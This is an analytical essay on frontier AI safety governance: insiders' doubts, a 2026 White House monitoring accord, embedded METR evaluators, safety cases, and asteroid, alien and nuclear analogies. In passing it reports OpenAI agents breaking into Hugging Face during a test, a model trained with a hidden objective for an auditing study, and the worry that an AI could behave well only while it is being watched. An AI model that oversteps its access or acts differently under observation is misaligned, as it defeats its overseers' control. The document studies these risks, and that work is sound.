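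The report raised the question of whether Anthropic had reached one of its own thresholds. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised a report on where the company stood in relation to its policy, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

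### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. A board committee would oversee everyone involved. The accord created no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord named no common auditor or testing method.

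The accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the companies. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim to" meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Outsiders can check whether a company has met these deadlines, but a company could meet all of them and still have poor safeguards. The accord also sets no penalty for ignoring an auditor, so the audits could become fantasy documents.

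### What insiders believe

Leaders of AI companies express many of the doubts themselves, whereas in the swine flu affair and before the Challenger launch, doubts did not reach the people in charge. Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that Musk has put the chance that AI destroys humanity as high as 20%, and that Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

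Yet Amodei also wrote in November that "with the right choices" people can make the risks very small. Both statements can be true. If the chance of disaster were 2% with the right choices by companies and governments and 50% without them, an overall risk of 25% would imply only about a 52% chance that they will choose well. Like the United Nations' statements about returning to 1.5°C, Amodei's reassurance depends on a condition that may not hold.

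The companies therefore look more like leaders who knowingly take a risk than leaders who hide one. However, they rarely say how likely their safety plans are to work, and this can't be inferred from a public estimate of the overall danger.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also made their concerns public in an open letter, "A Right to Warn", which six of them signed anonymously. They said that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). Until May 2024, OpenAI had told departing staff that they could lose shares they had already earned if they didn't sign an agreement never to criticise it. One of the letter's signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign that agreement, although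 the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI abandoned the practice after Vox exposed it. Because former employees had faced this threat, their earlier silence is poor evidence that they were satisfied.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a much bigger letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development, and warned that capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the letter helped to "establish common knowledge". Joint statements create such knowledge, which helps when people are each waiting for others to speak first.

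The letter is weaker evidence of a split between staff and their leaders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, signed it, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a supportive statement from OpenAI. The signatories asked for a way to slow down in future, and people fairly happy with their employer's safety plan could have agreed with that.

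Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings. This time, important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. Jon Benton, who had left Anthropic shortly before Coxon, said AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Hours before Coxon's announcement, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New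 Warnings* (2026).

These people dissented openly. The best evidence of private doubt is a company chat that the New York Times saw after Coxon resigned. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote, and another said Coxon "took the group chat public". The report, republished in The Straits Times as *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, also quotes Connor Leahy, a campaigner for regulation, who said people had kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist. The messages suggest that some staff had been telling each other things they wouldn't say in public. They don't show how many agreed, or how likely staff thought Anthropic's safeguards were to work.

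Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published 12 video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, a risk he considered absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that the group is unrepresentative, because it approached people through its own contacts and safety researchers are overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

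The same article describes a much larger survey of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad was 10%, and the mean was 18%. Only about a tenth of the people contacted responded, and most AI researchers do not work on a frontier company's safety plan.

There is plenty of evidence that insiders fear AI, but very little about how likely they privately think particular plans are to work. No one seems to have published an anonymous survey of staff at these companies on how likely their employer's plan is to work. No internal memo giving a plan poor odds seems to have become public either, unlike the memos that Bowles wrote about Cuba and Alyeska's managers wrote about oil spills.

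### Why worried companies keep going

Axios describes the companies as in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both slowed down. Whether this is accurate depends on how much a company cares about a catastrophe. Suppose two companies are level, and either would gain 10 units by pulling ahead and lose 10 by falling behind. The chance of a catastrophe is 20% if both race, 15% if one does and 5% if neither does.

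| Loss the company expects from a catastrophe | Best choice if the rival slows | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 units | Race | Race |
| 100 to 200 units | Slow | Race |
| Over 200 units | Slow | Slow |

Only a company in the first row is in a prisoner's dilemma, and it would have to be forced to slow down. A company in the second row will slow down if it can verify that its rival is doing so too. Altman placed OpenAI in this row when he told staff that it was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, though a company in the first row might say the same. A company in the third row should slow down on its own. Irving thinks companies exaggerate how much of their problem is coordination and could simply stop.

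Companies also fear that agreeing to slow down together could breach antitrust law, which is why Amodei wants government help with such a deal. An American agreement would not bind Chinese companies, and China has called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

Investors add to the pressure. In autumn 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and new capabilities help justify a high share price. Employees who own shares also benefit from a high price, so they have a financial reason to keep their doubts private until after the sale. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people were right to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

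Anthropic's leaders also believe that a careful developer should stay near the front. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Some evidence supports his theory. When he promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI.

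Amodei admits that staying ahead also accelerates the whole field. His argument resembles Thomson's effectiveness trap, because Anthropic can justify each faster model by saying it will give the company influence over its rivals. Anthropic does at least use some of that influence in public. Individual researchers reason similarly. Nanda said he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risks.

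### Can anyone recognise a real solution?

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence, doubts that institutions could tell which safety plans to trust. He imagines several teams asking officials for permission to continue. One points out how rarely its AI says anything offensive. Another has tests suggesting that its AI can't yet deceive people. Others plan to have AI systems do the alignment research or report on one another. Each team can offer an argument and some evidence, but nobody has a good enough theory to show which plans would work.

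Suppose one in ten proposed solutions is real, and a test passes every real one and 30% of the illusory ones. A solution that passes has only a 27% chance of being real. For officials to be 90% sure that a passing solution is real, the test could pass at most about 1% of illusory ones. They would also need to know that the test was this accurate, which is difficult if they have never seen a solution fail in the situation that matters.

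Soares and his colleagues argue that a safety solution has to work the first time an AI is powerful enough to escape human control, although people can only test it safely on weaker systems. David Parnas had the same worry about missile defence software. An AI might even behave well during tests because it recognises that people could still correct it.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, accepts that people may get only one attempt at the critical moment, but has long argued that they can learn a lot from earlier failures. If capabilities grow gradually, researchers can see how well a method still works at each level. Soares therefore also has to argue that the last step will be very different from the earlier ones. Even so, when Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, he said he did not think the industry was on track to make the risk of losing control acceptably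 low.

Researchers can also measure how often their tests miss a problem by deliberately creating one. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four other teams to find out what it was. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could chat with the model but had no access to its inner workings or training data, did not. This directly answers part of Soares's argument, because it gives officials a way to compare tests. However, people had designed the hidden objective, and the model was not capable of outwitting everyone who examined it.

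The title of an August 2026 paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, summarises the case for using AI to do alignment research. If this also holds for more capable systems, companies could run thousands of automated researchers and make much faster progress on safety. But a failure has to be noticed before it can be mitigated, and an illusory solution is dangerous because nobody has noticed that it is failing.

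If AI doubles the pace of both safety and capabilities research, researchers can finish as much safety work as before by the time models reach a dangerous level, but governments, auditors and courts would have only half as long to respond.

### The case against slowing down

Both Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. Nvidia makes most of the chips used for AI, so Huang has a financial interest in fast development, but people without that interest have also argued against a slowdown. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", expect its effects to arrive over decades because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse and accidents than restrict AI tightly, which they warn would concentrate control of it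 in a few hands.

METR's findings offer these sceptics some support. On average, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The staff may have exaggerated, or other parts of the work may have held them back. But METR found no sign of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

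The Hugging Face incident is harder to fit into their view, because the agents attacked another company without first being widely adopted. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The incident shows that companies can lose control of agents for a while, but not whether they could lose control of something much more dangerous.

Slowing down could also delay medical advances. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He therefore opposes a complete pause, but says that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In 2023 he thought a slowdown made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time.

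### Whistleblower laws, evaluators and safety cases

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks at frontier AI companies if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to their managers. Large companies must also provide an anonymous way to report problems internally. The law would help someone who had found a dangerous fault or a false statement, but it does much less for an engineer who thinks a legal safety plan has a 20% chance of working, and it doesn't protect her if she tells a newspaper.

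Evaluators embedded in an AI company could learn of its experts' doubts about a safety plan without anyone having to report them. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

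Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks, which Anthropic had used as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. In December Mowshowitz wrote that AI companies were not providing all the access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

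Removing information can also make a finding hard to check. Anthropic cut a lot from METR's November report, which came from a separate project. The cuts included the analysis of what might slow progress down. McCandlish admitted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. This concern is reasonable and will apply to many of the most important findings.

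METR could also fill the biggest gap in the evidence about insiders. It has already informally polled Anthropic's staff about their productivity. It could ask them anonymously how likely they think the company's safety plan is to work, and publish the range of answers without revealing technical secrets.

Evaluators have no power to stop anything. A stronger remedy would be to require a company to produce a safety case before it continues training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company would have to show that it is safe to go on, whereas Thiokol's engineers were expected to show that it was unsafe to launch Challenger the night before the flight. Checking models only before release would be too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and METR found that Anthropic had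 trained three powerful models between July and October 2026 that it had not yet released.

Other industries already rely on safety cases, with mixed results. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. It had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades. They had treated the work largely as paperwork and missed the design flaws that probably caused the fire.

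An AI company could write a similar document, especially if the company chose who would judge it. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for complying with SB 53 and another that it treats as its real policy. A regulator could make a safety case harder to fake by having outsiders look for flaws in it, and by making the company state beforehand which test results would cause it to stop training.

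## Asteroids, aliens and other comparisons used to judge plans for AI

No past case shows whether an AI company's safety plan would work, so people arguing about these plans often use comparisons instead. They ask what a government would do about an approaching asteroid or a fleet of aliens, and argue that it should treat AI the same way.

Many of these comparisons are thought experiments, which fix some features of an invented case in order to judge the effect of another. They can show what follows if those features hold, but not that the real case has them. Suppose a safety plan in a story is bound to fail because the threat grows quickly, nobody can test the plan beforehand and nobody can correct a mistake. If AI has an 80% chance of having each of these features, independently of the others, it has only about a 51% chance of having all three. If AI lacks any of them, the plan might still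 fail, but the story gives no reason to think so.

Anyone who draws an analogy is also claiming that the two cases share the important features, and that claim needs evidence from outside the analogy. Asteroids are a useful first example because they are both a common comparison and a real threat that officials have rehearsed for.

### Three rehearsals for an asteroid

In January 1967 Paul Sandorff, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked his students to plan how to save the Earth from Icarus, an asteroid that would pass nearby in June 1968. He told them to assume it would instead hit the Atlantic with the force of 500 billion tons of TNT. They had 70 weeks and could use only existing technology.

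*The students who developed a plan to stop Armageddon* (Degroot, 2025) describes a plan to send six Saturn V Moon rockets, each carrying a 100-megaton hydrogen bomb, to the asteroid Icarus. The first bomb would explode about 100 feet from Icarus and vaporise part of its surface, which would push the asteroid off course. The others would push it again or destroy any fragments heading for Earth. The students estimated that the plan had a 71% chance of working and would cost no more than 1% of America's GDP.

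They presented the plan publicly that May. The 71% figure was less reliable than it sounds, because no Saturn V had flown yet and, by Degroot's figures, the bombs would have been about five times as powerful as the largest in the American arsenal.

Icarus passed safely, as astronomers had expected. The students had realised that a gentle push works if a rocket reaches an asteroid years before it would hit, while the asteroid is far from the Sun and moving slowly. This was their most useful conclusion, and it did not depend on Sandorff's false assumption. They therefore thought the first step was to find dangerous asteroids early, which the United States began to do in earnest about three decades later.

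NASA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) have since run several tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through their decisions in an invented emergency. In February 2022 more than 200 people took part in one about an asteroid discovered six months before it might hit. *Inside the Wargame Where Earth Faces a Killer Asteroid* (Andrews, 2024) reports that the emergency manager of Winston-Salem, North Carolina, had volunteered his city as the place the asteroid would hit. Astronomers in the scenario first put the chance of an impact at 1 in 2,500, and raised it to 5% within days. The estimate was 71% by the first session and 100% two months before the impact.

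Experts told participants in the exercise that nobody could deflect the asteroid or even launch a probe in time to examine it. The last resort was to hit it with a nuclear missile shortly before impact. NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 4 After Action Report* (2022) concluded that nobody adequately understood this option, including its chance of success. In the final session, the asteroid exploded above Winston-Salem and flattened the city.

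"The participants could do nothing to prevent the impact," Emma Rainey, who helped design the exercise, said in Scientific American's *NASA Asteroid Threat Practice Drill Shows We're Not Ready*. The city's destruction therefore doesn't show how a real emergency would end, just as the umpires' assumptions about bombing limited what the Vietnam war games could prove. The organisers also told local officials that 20% of residents would refuse to leave, so the exercise could not show how many would refuse in reality.

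The organisers learned more from the parts they had left open. Local officials found some of the scientific briefings too detailed and said they mainly needed to know what would happen, when and where. NASA listed 11 gaps in the country's preparations, including its limited ability to launch a probe quickly.

In April 2024 about 95 people rehearsed responding to an imaginary asteroid with a 72% chance of hitting the Earth in 14 years. It could be from 60 to 800 metres across, and no telescope would be able to see it for the next seven months. NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* (2024) sets out three options.

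| Option | Estimated cost | What officials would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for telescopes | Not given | A more accurate orbit, from November 2024 |
| Fly a probe past the asteroid | $200–400 million | Images and a better idea of its size, by July 2027 or July 2028 |
| Send a probe to stay beside it | $800 million to $1 billion | Its mass and composition, and perhaps a way to deflect it for $200–300 million more |

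Most participants preferred the second option, according to Live Science's *No, NASA hasn't warned of an impending asteroid strike in 2038*. But senior American officials predicted that Congress probably wouldn't pay for a probe until an impact was certain.

Congress would have little reason to wait until an impact was certain. A slide from NASA's *5th Interagency Planetary Defense Tabletop Exercise* (2024) estimates that an impact would affect 270,000 people on average, or about 200,000 after allowing for the 28% chance of a miss. Certainty of an impact would therefore raise the expected harm by only about 40%. If a $400 million probe made governments ten percentage points more likely to prevent the damage, it would protect about 20,000 people on average, for roughly $20,000 each, before counting the cost of deflection.

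Delay would also reduce the time available to build a probe. Engineers usually need three years to build one of this kind, but starting in November 2024 would give them only 34 months before the launch date of September 2027. NASA's report identified 13 gaps, including that nobody had worked out clearly enough when each option would expire or how much risk should trigger a mission.

Some news outlets then reported the invented asteroid as a real NASA warning, mistaking the organisers' starting assumption for a discovery.

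### The asteroid that might have hit in 2032

Astronomers discovered a real asteroid threat, 2024 YR4, on 27 December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and it prompted the first threat notice ever issued by the UN-backed International Asteroid Warning Network. The estimated chance of it hitting the Earth in December 2032 peaked at 3.1% in mid-February 2025. About a week later, new observations had reduced that estimate to almost zero. Astronomers ruled out a collision with the Moon a year later, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*.

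It is normal for the estimated chance of an asteroid impact to rise and then suddenly fall. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line 100 Earth widths long, and that every point on the line is equally likely. The Earth covers 1% of the line, so the chance of an impact is 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 32 Earth widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. Further observations will probably show that the Earth isn't on the line, and the chance will then fall to zero.

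Anyone could follow these odds online, but officials said much less about what they could do if the danger remained. Patrick Michel, the lead scientist of Hera, a European mission that studies how to deflect asteroids, later said that deflecting or destroying 2024 YR4 was "not infeasible" but "would not have allowed us any error". He called this "something we didn't really say to the public", explaining that experts had been fairly sure the risk would disappear. His comments appear in Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses*.

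The main difficulty was that fewer than eight years remained. In 2022 NASA's DART mission had changed a harmless asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, but simulations suggested that one such collision would take ten years to move a 90-metre asteroid far enough. A nuclear bomb might have worked faster, but using one in space would have been illegal and could have worsened tensions between nuclear powers.

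This was a mild case of private doubt, because nobody seems to have claimed that a deflection would succeed. Experts were also right to expect the asteroid to miss, since the chance of impact was 3.1%.

But 2024 YR4 was due to disappear from view in April 2025 and stay hidden until 2028. If the odds of impact had still been 3% when it disappeared, governments would have had to decide whether to build a mission against an asteroid that was probably harmless. People in Lagos and Mumbai, which both lay under its possible path, would have needed to know how likely the mission was to work. Saying nothing about this did no harm for a few weeks, but it could have done a lot over the next three years.

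### Six comparisons with AI

In TIME in 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark compared AI to an approaching asteroid. He asked readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave the asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. A survey had found roughly that level of concern among AI researchers, and Tegmark asked why governments were so much calmer about AI. The comparison is most effective against the view that it is too early to worry, because nobody would wait until the year before an impact to start work. But AI researchers mostly rely on personal judgment to estimate the risk, while astronomers can calculate the odds of an impact from measured orbits.

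Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, imagines that a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity replies with an out-of-office message. Russell is also mocking complacency, but unlike the asteroid comparison, his story illustrates that a more intelligent species could endanger people even if they had no idea what it wanted. The main objection is that aliens would arrive fully formed, whereas developers build AI in stages, can test each version and could choose not to build the next one.

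The philosopher Nick Bostrom begins his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with some sparrows who decide to find an owl's egg and raise the owl as a helper. One suggests learning how to tame owls first, but the others think finding an egg will be hard enough and set off to look for one. Bostrom's point is that learning to tame owls should come first, and the fable illustrates well how people might bring a danger on themselves because they want its benefits. But readers know that owls eat sparrows, whereas nobody knows whether advanced AI would be hostile. The few sparrows who stay behind also find it hard to study taming without an owl, and AI companies similarly argue that they need to build powerful models in order to study their safety.

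*A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* (2014), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, retells the early history of nuclear weapons as a story about a country called Nacirema. Nacirema develops a revolutionary technology and uses it abroad, killing hundreds of thousands of people. Its experts expect a rival to need at least another decade to copy it. A famous scientist proposes an ultimatum that the rival accept inspections or be destroyed. The politicians do nothing useful, and the rival succeeds in half the expected time. Branwen reveals only at the end that the technology is nuclear fission, the rival is the Soviet Union and the scientist is John von Neumann.

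Branwen wanted to challenge the hope that leaders will respond well once a danger is obvious. The disguise reduces hindsight bias by making readers judge the decision before they know which one it was. But commenters objected that the ultimatum was a terrible plan, so the politicians may have been right to ignore it. Branwen replied that surviving the Cold War does not prove that ignoring it was safer, because nobody would be around to criticise the decision if it had ended in disaster. That is a good point, but it doesn't show that the ultimatum was safer either.

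The parable is also unfair to the politicians. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The evidence for von Neumann's part is weak, since his best-known remark in favour of attacking the Soviet Union appeared in a magazine after his death.

The commenters also argued about whether inspections could have worked. One thought the United States would have needed to keep inspectors permanently in every research institute, in allied countries as well as hostile ones. Branwen answered that inspectors could have focused on a few things every bomb programme needs, such as uranium ore, specialised equipment and large amounts of electricity.

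OpenAI's leaders relied on a similar idea in 2023 when they suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The comparison is strongest for training the largest models, which takes huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide. It is weaker once a model has been trained, because the model is software and, unlike uranium, can be copied by a thief. Nuclear inspections can also fail. Iraq accepted IAEA inspections in the 1980s but still ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991.

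People use the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to argue for opposite policies. In 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a similar programme to develop AI as capable as people, while others have called for one devoted to AI safety. The project tested a bomb within three years, which is good evidence that a government can achieve a great deal quickly. But its physicists understood the basic theory and could easily tell whether a bomb worked, whereas nobody has an equally clear test of whether an AI system is safe.

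The history of the Manhattan Project is also a reason to be wary of races. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany would not, Joseph Rotblat left, the only scientist known to have quit over conscience. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a Manhattan Project for AI might provoke China to sabotage it.

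### Changing one feature at a time

Neustadt and May's advice to list likenesses and differences, from their work after the swine flu affair, applies equally well to the asteroid comparison.

| Question | Large asteroid | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Could it kill billions of people? | Yes | Possibly |
| Does it help to start early? | Yes | Probably |
| Do experts agree on the odds? | Yes, once they have good observations | No |
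| Who causes the threat? | Nobody | The people who build and use it |
| Are there benefits in letting it come? | No | Yes, perhaps enormous ones |
| Do scientists understand how it behaves? | Its orbit very well, its structure less so | Only in part |

Suppose every astronomer agrees that an asteroid has a 10% chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone. Governments should then start work immediately, pay for better information, cooperate with each other and deflect the asteroid at almost any cost. Each difference in the table affects these conclusions differently.

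**The experts disagree.** Suppose an asteroid impact would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and a defence that always works costs 50. If astronomers agree that the chance of impact is 10%, governments should buy the defence, because the expected loss without it is 100. But suppose half the astronomers say 1% and the other half say 19%, and a study could show which half is right. Governments could then skip the defence if the chance is 1%, accepting an expected loss of 10, and buy it for 50 if the chance is 19%. The average cost falls from 50 to 30, so the study is worth up to 20 units. Disagreement is therefore a reason to spend more on finding out, as long as the answer will come in time. If it won't, governments should still buy the defence, because the average estimate is 10%.

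**People cause the threat.** If several mining companies were towing the asteroid towards the Earth, starting early would still make sense, but governments would no longer need a rocket, because they could order the companies to stop. Cooperation would be more important than with a natural asteroid, but also more difficult, because a company could secretly keep towing while its rivals held back.

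Suppose the asteroid contains a mineral that would save a million lives a year, and the companies can park it safely in orbit if all goes well. Deflecting it, almost whatever that takes, is no longer the obvious choice. With eight billion people at risk, a year's delay would on average save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than 1 in 8,000. That is a small reduction, and counting future generations would make the required reduction smaller still. But if the delay did not make the arrival any safer, a million people would die for no benefit, and a delay that let a more careless company get ahead would be even worse.

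Suppose nobody understands how the asteroid moves, so a push might send it the wrong way, and tests on small asteroids reveal little about large ones. Spending everything on one method of deflection would be unwise. Governments should still start early and pay for information, but they should also try several methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

The best argument for slowing AI development depends on two ways in which AI differs from an asteroid. Scientists don't understand AI well enough, and people control when it arrives. The argument needs both differences. If a natural asteroid behaved unpredictably, governments couldn't postpone its arrival while scientists studied it, but if companies were towing it, governments could make them wait.

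### How comparisons change people's minds

In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked American students how their government should respond to an invented crisis in which a small country faced an aggressive neighbour. Some read a version with incidental reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, and others read one with reminders of Vietnam, such as refugees in small boats. Students who read the first version recommended stronger intervention. Yet they did not rate the crisis as more similar to the Second World War, so they may not have noticed what had influenced them.

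Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky reported a similar effect in 2011. They described crime in an invented city as either a beast or a virus and asked people what the city should do. About 74% of those who read about a beast suggested more policing and punishment, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. But Gerard Steen and colleagues found no such effect in four similar experiments published in 2014. Metaphors probably influence people's views, but perhaps only a little.

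These studies were about war and crime, so they can't show how much comparing AI to an asteroid changes anyone's opinion of it. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI law and policy, catalogued 55 analogies for AI in 2023. An official could guard against being swayed by any one of them by asking the same question with another comparison in mind. If she would fund a project when she thinks of AI as an asteroid but not when she thinks of it as electricity, she needs to work out which difference between the two changed her answer.

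### Planning on a convenient assumption

Raymond Arnold, who runs planning workshops for AI safety researchers, used the video game Baba Is You to study how people plan when they can't experiment. Players normally solve its puzzles by moving objects around and seeing what happens. Arnold asked three junior researchers to write a complete plan before making any moves, and to estimate the chance that each step would work.

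Each of the three researchers looked at a difficult level and decided it was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. They put the chance that it was true at about 70%. All three plans failed. They chose new assumptions, again gave them about 70%, and failed again. After a third round they had made nine predictions, all of them wrong. If their estimates had been accurate and independent, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 40,000.

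Part of their reasoning was sound. The designer of a puzzle guarantees that it has a solution, so a player who has ruled out every other route should become more confident in the one that remains. But the researchers had searched less thoroughly than they thought. Suppose a player gives an assumption a 20% chance of being true. To raise that to 70%, she must think the chance that she has missed another solution is at most about 11%. If she thinks that chance is 50%, she should raise her confidence in the assumption only to 33%.

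In a real emergency, nobody guarantees that a solution exists, so failing to find a second plan is no reason to become more confident in the first. The player's estimate should stay at 20%. People make this mistake when they say a safety plan will probably work because the alternative is hopeless. It may still be right to try the plan, since a 20% chance is better than none.

This was an informal exercise with three people and no comparison group, and the researchers had found the easier levels manageable. A later group that included more experienced people did better. One of them solved the puzzle on the first try, and another failed but had given suitably low odds. Critics also said that the results were just as much a reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, which depend on abstract reasoning about something equally unfamiliar. They are partly right, but the researchers' errors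 all leaned towards whatever would make the plan work, which is a particular reason to be wary of the people who wrote the plan.

### Sceptics

Some well-known researchers think any comparison with catastrophes is wrong. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, said in 2015 that he worried about hostile AI no more than about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there. The two men disagreed mainly about whether anybody was seriously trying to build superintelligence. That was a reasonable dispute in 2015, but several companies now say they are trying to build it.

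In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared urgent work on controlling superintelligence to demanding in 1925 that somebody make transatlantic jet travel safe. Nobody could have done much about it before engineers invented the jet engine. If superintelligent AI will be very different from today's models, LeCun is right that much of today's safety research may turn out to be useless. But his comparison is less reassuring about the speed and scale of events, because airlines had decades to learn from small accidents and no crash could threaten people everywhere.

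Timnit Gebru and other critics object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does, such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about them but no less worried about present harms. The experiments measured individual opinion, so politicians and journalists might still neglect one problem while dealing with the other.

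Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They pointed out that there is no record of similar events to calculate the odds from, and no accepted theory to derive them from. This is a strong objection to treating a 10% estimate for AI like a 10% estimate for an asteroid. But it applies equally to an estimate close to zero, so a government still has to decide what to do without a reliable figure.

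Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. This comparison needs the same checks as the asteroid comparison. It is useful for predicting how quickly a hospital or a law firm will change its routines, but less useful for understanding AI agents that act outside the organisations that use them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.
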